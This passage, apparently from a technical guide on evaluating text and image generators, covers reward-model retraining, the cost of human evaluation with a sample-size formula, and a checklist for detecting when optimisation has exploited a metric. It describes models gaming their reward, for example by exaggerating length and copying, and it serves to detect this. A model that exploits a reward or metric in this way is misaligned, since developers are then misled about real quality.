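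Retraining a reward model causes a similar problem, because the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt fits the data equally well, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Suppose the old model gives last month's answers an average of 2.0, and the new one gives this month's answers 1.5. This difference doesn't show that the answers got worse. If the new model gives last month's answers 0.5, the answers have improved by a full point on its scale. Developers should therefore keep earlier outputs and rescore them with each new version.

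Retraining also needs labels. The developer of a discriminator already knows which images are real, but a reward model needs fresh human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues mention this need as a reason to use a KL penalty instead. Synthetic errors like those in MetricX-24's training data are easier to obtain, but they cover only anticipated faults. A critic retrained only on recent outputs might also stop detecting old faults, which could then reappear in the generator's outputs, so it makes sense to keep earlier examples in the training data.

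A developer who retrains the critic still needs a fixed metric for reporting results. AdvFD, for example, retrained one feature network throughout but measured progress with frozen ones.

### Human evaluation

Human evaluation avoids most of the errors that learned metrics share. On Kohli's three sets of sentence pairs, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

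Human ratings are expensive mainly because raters disagree. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. A simple model shows how this affects the number of comparisons needed. Suppose one of two outputs is really better and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two raters then agree with probability $A=(1-e)^2+e^2$, which rearranges to $(1-2e)^2=2A-1$. If a new system is really better on a share $0.5+\delta$ of items, raters choose it on a share $0.5+\delta(1-2e)$. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the number of comparisons has to be about

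$$N\approx\frac{1.96}{\delta^2\,(2A-1)}$$

For a system better on 55% of items, this gives 784 comparisons with perfect raters, about 1,570 at 75% agreement and 3,920 at 60%. Even with perfect raters, a study with 120 pairs, the size of Chang and colleagues' test of BLEU as a reward, could reliably detect a system only if it was better on at least about 63% of items. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that nothing improved.

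Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, and training can exploit that bias. In Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, the summaries that people chose were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more from the post. Training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Image generators similarly picked up raters' bias towards attractive faces. Metric interference can therefore occur with people in place of a model. If a developer recruits similar raters with similar instructions for the final evaluation, those raters may reward the exaggerated feature again.

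Raters can reduce this problem by marking specific errors against the source, as in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), instead of giving an overall preference. Comparing outputs of similar length also helps raters avoid mistaking length for quality.

### A checking procedure

Some checks are simple enough to run before any optimisation. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested translation metrics on empty strings, text in the wrong language and mostly nonsensical output from early in a translator's training. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 had some trouble ranking the worst systems. UvA-MT, a metric based on average token probability, scored the very worst systems about as highly as good competition entries. Training a weak translator on such a metric could reward bad output from the start.

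A developer who has optimised a metric and wants to report progress can take these steps:

1. List every metric used to filter data, choose a model version, rerank outputs or supply a reward. Treat all of them, and any metric with the same base model or training ratings, as compromised.
2. Stress-test the target metric with empty, repeated, truncated and wrong-language outputs, as He and colleagues and Knowles and colleagues did. Add a program to catch any failure that a simple rule can detect.
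3. Produce a baseline from the same system without the metric, using greedy decoding instead of a single random sample.
4. Score both sets of outputs with the most accurate unrelated metric available. Count how often the target score rises while the other falls, and compare this with the rate for an improvement that didn't involve the metric.
5. Compare length, repetition, variety, language and the use of numbers in the two sets. Then read the outputs with the largest gains on the target metric, where exploitation is most likely to be visible.
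6. Ask people to compare a random sample of outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which system produced them. Set the number of comparisons from the smallest improvement worth detecting.
7. Report the human result with its margin of error, followed by the unrelated metric. Give the target score last, together with the number of candidates or training steps used to raise it.
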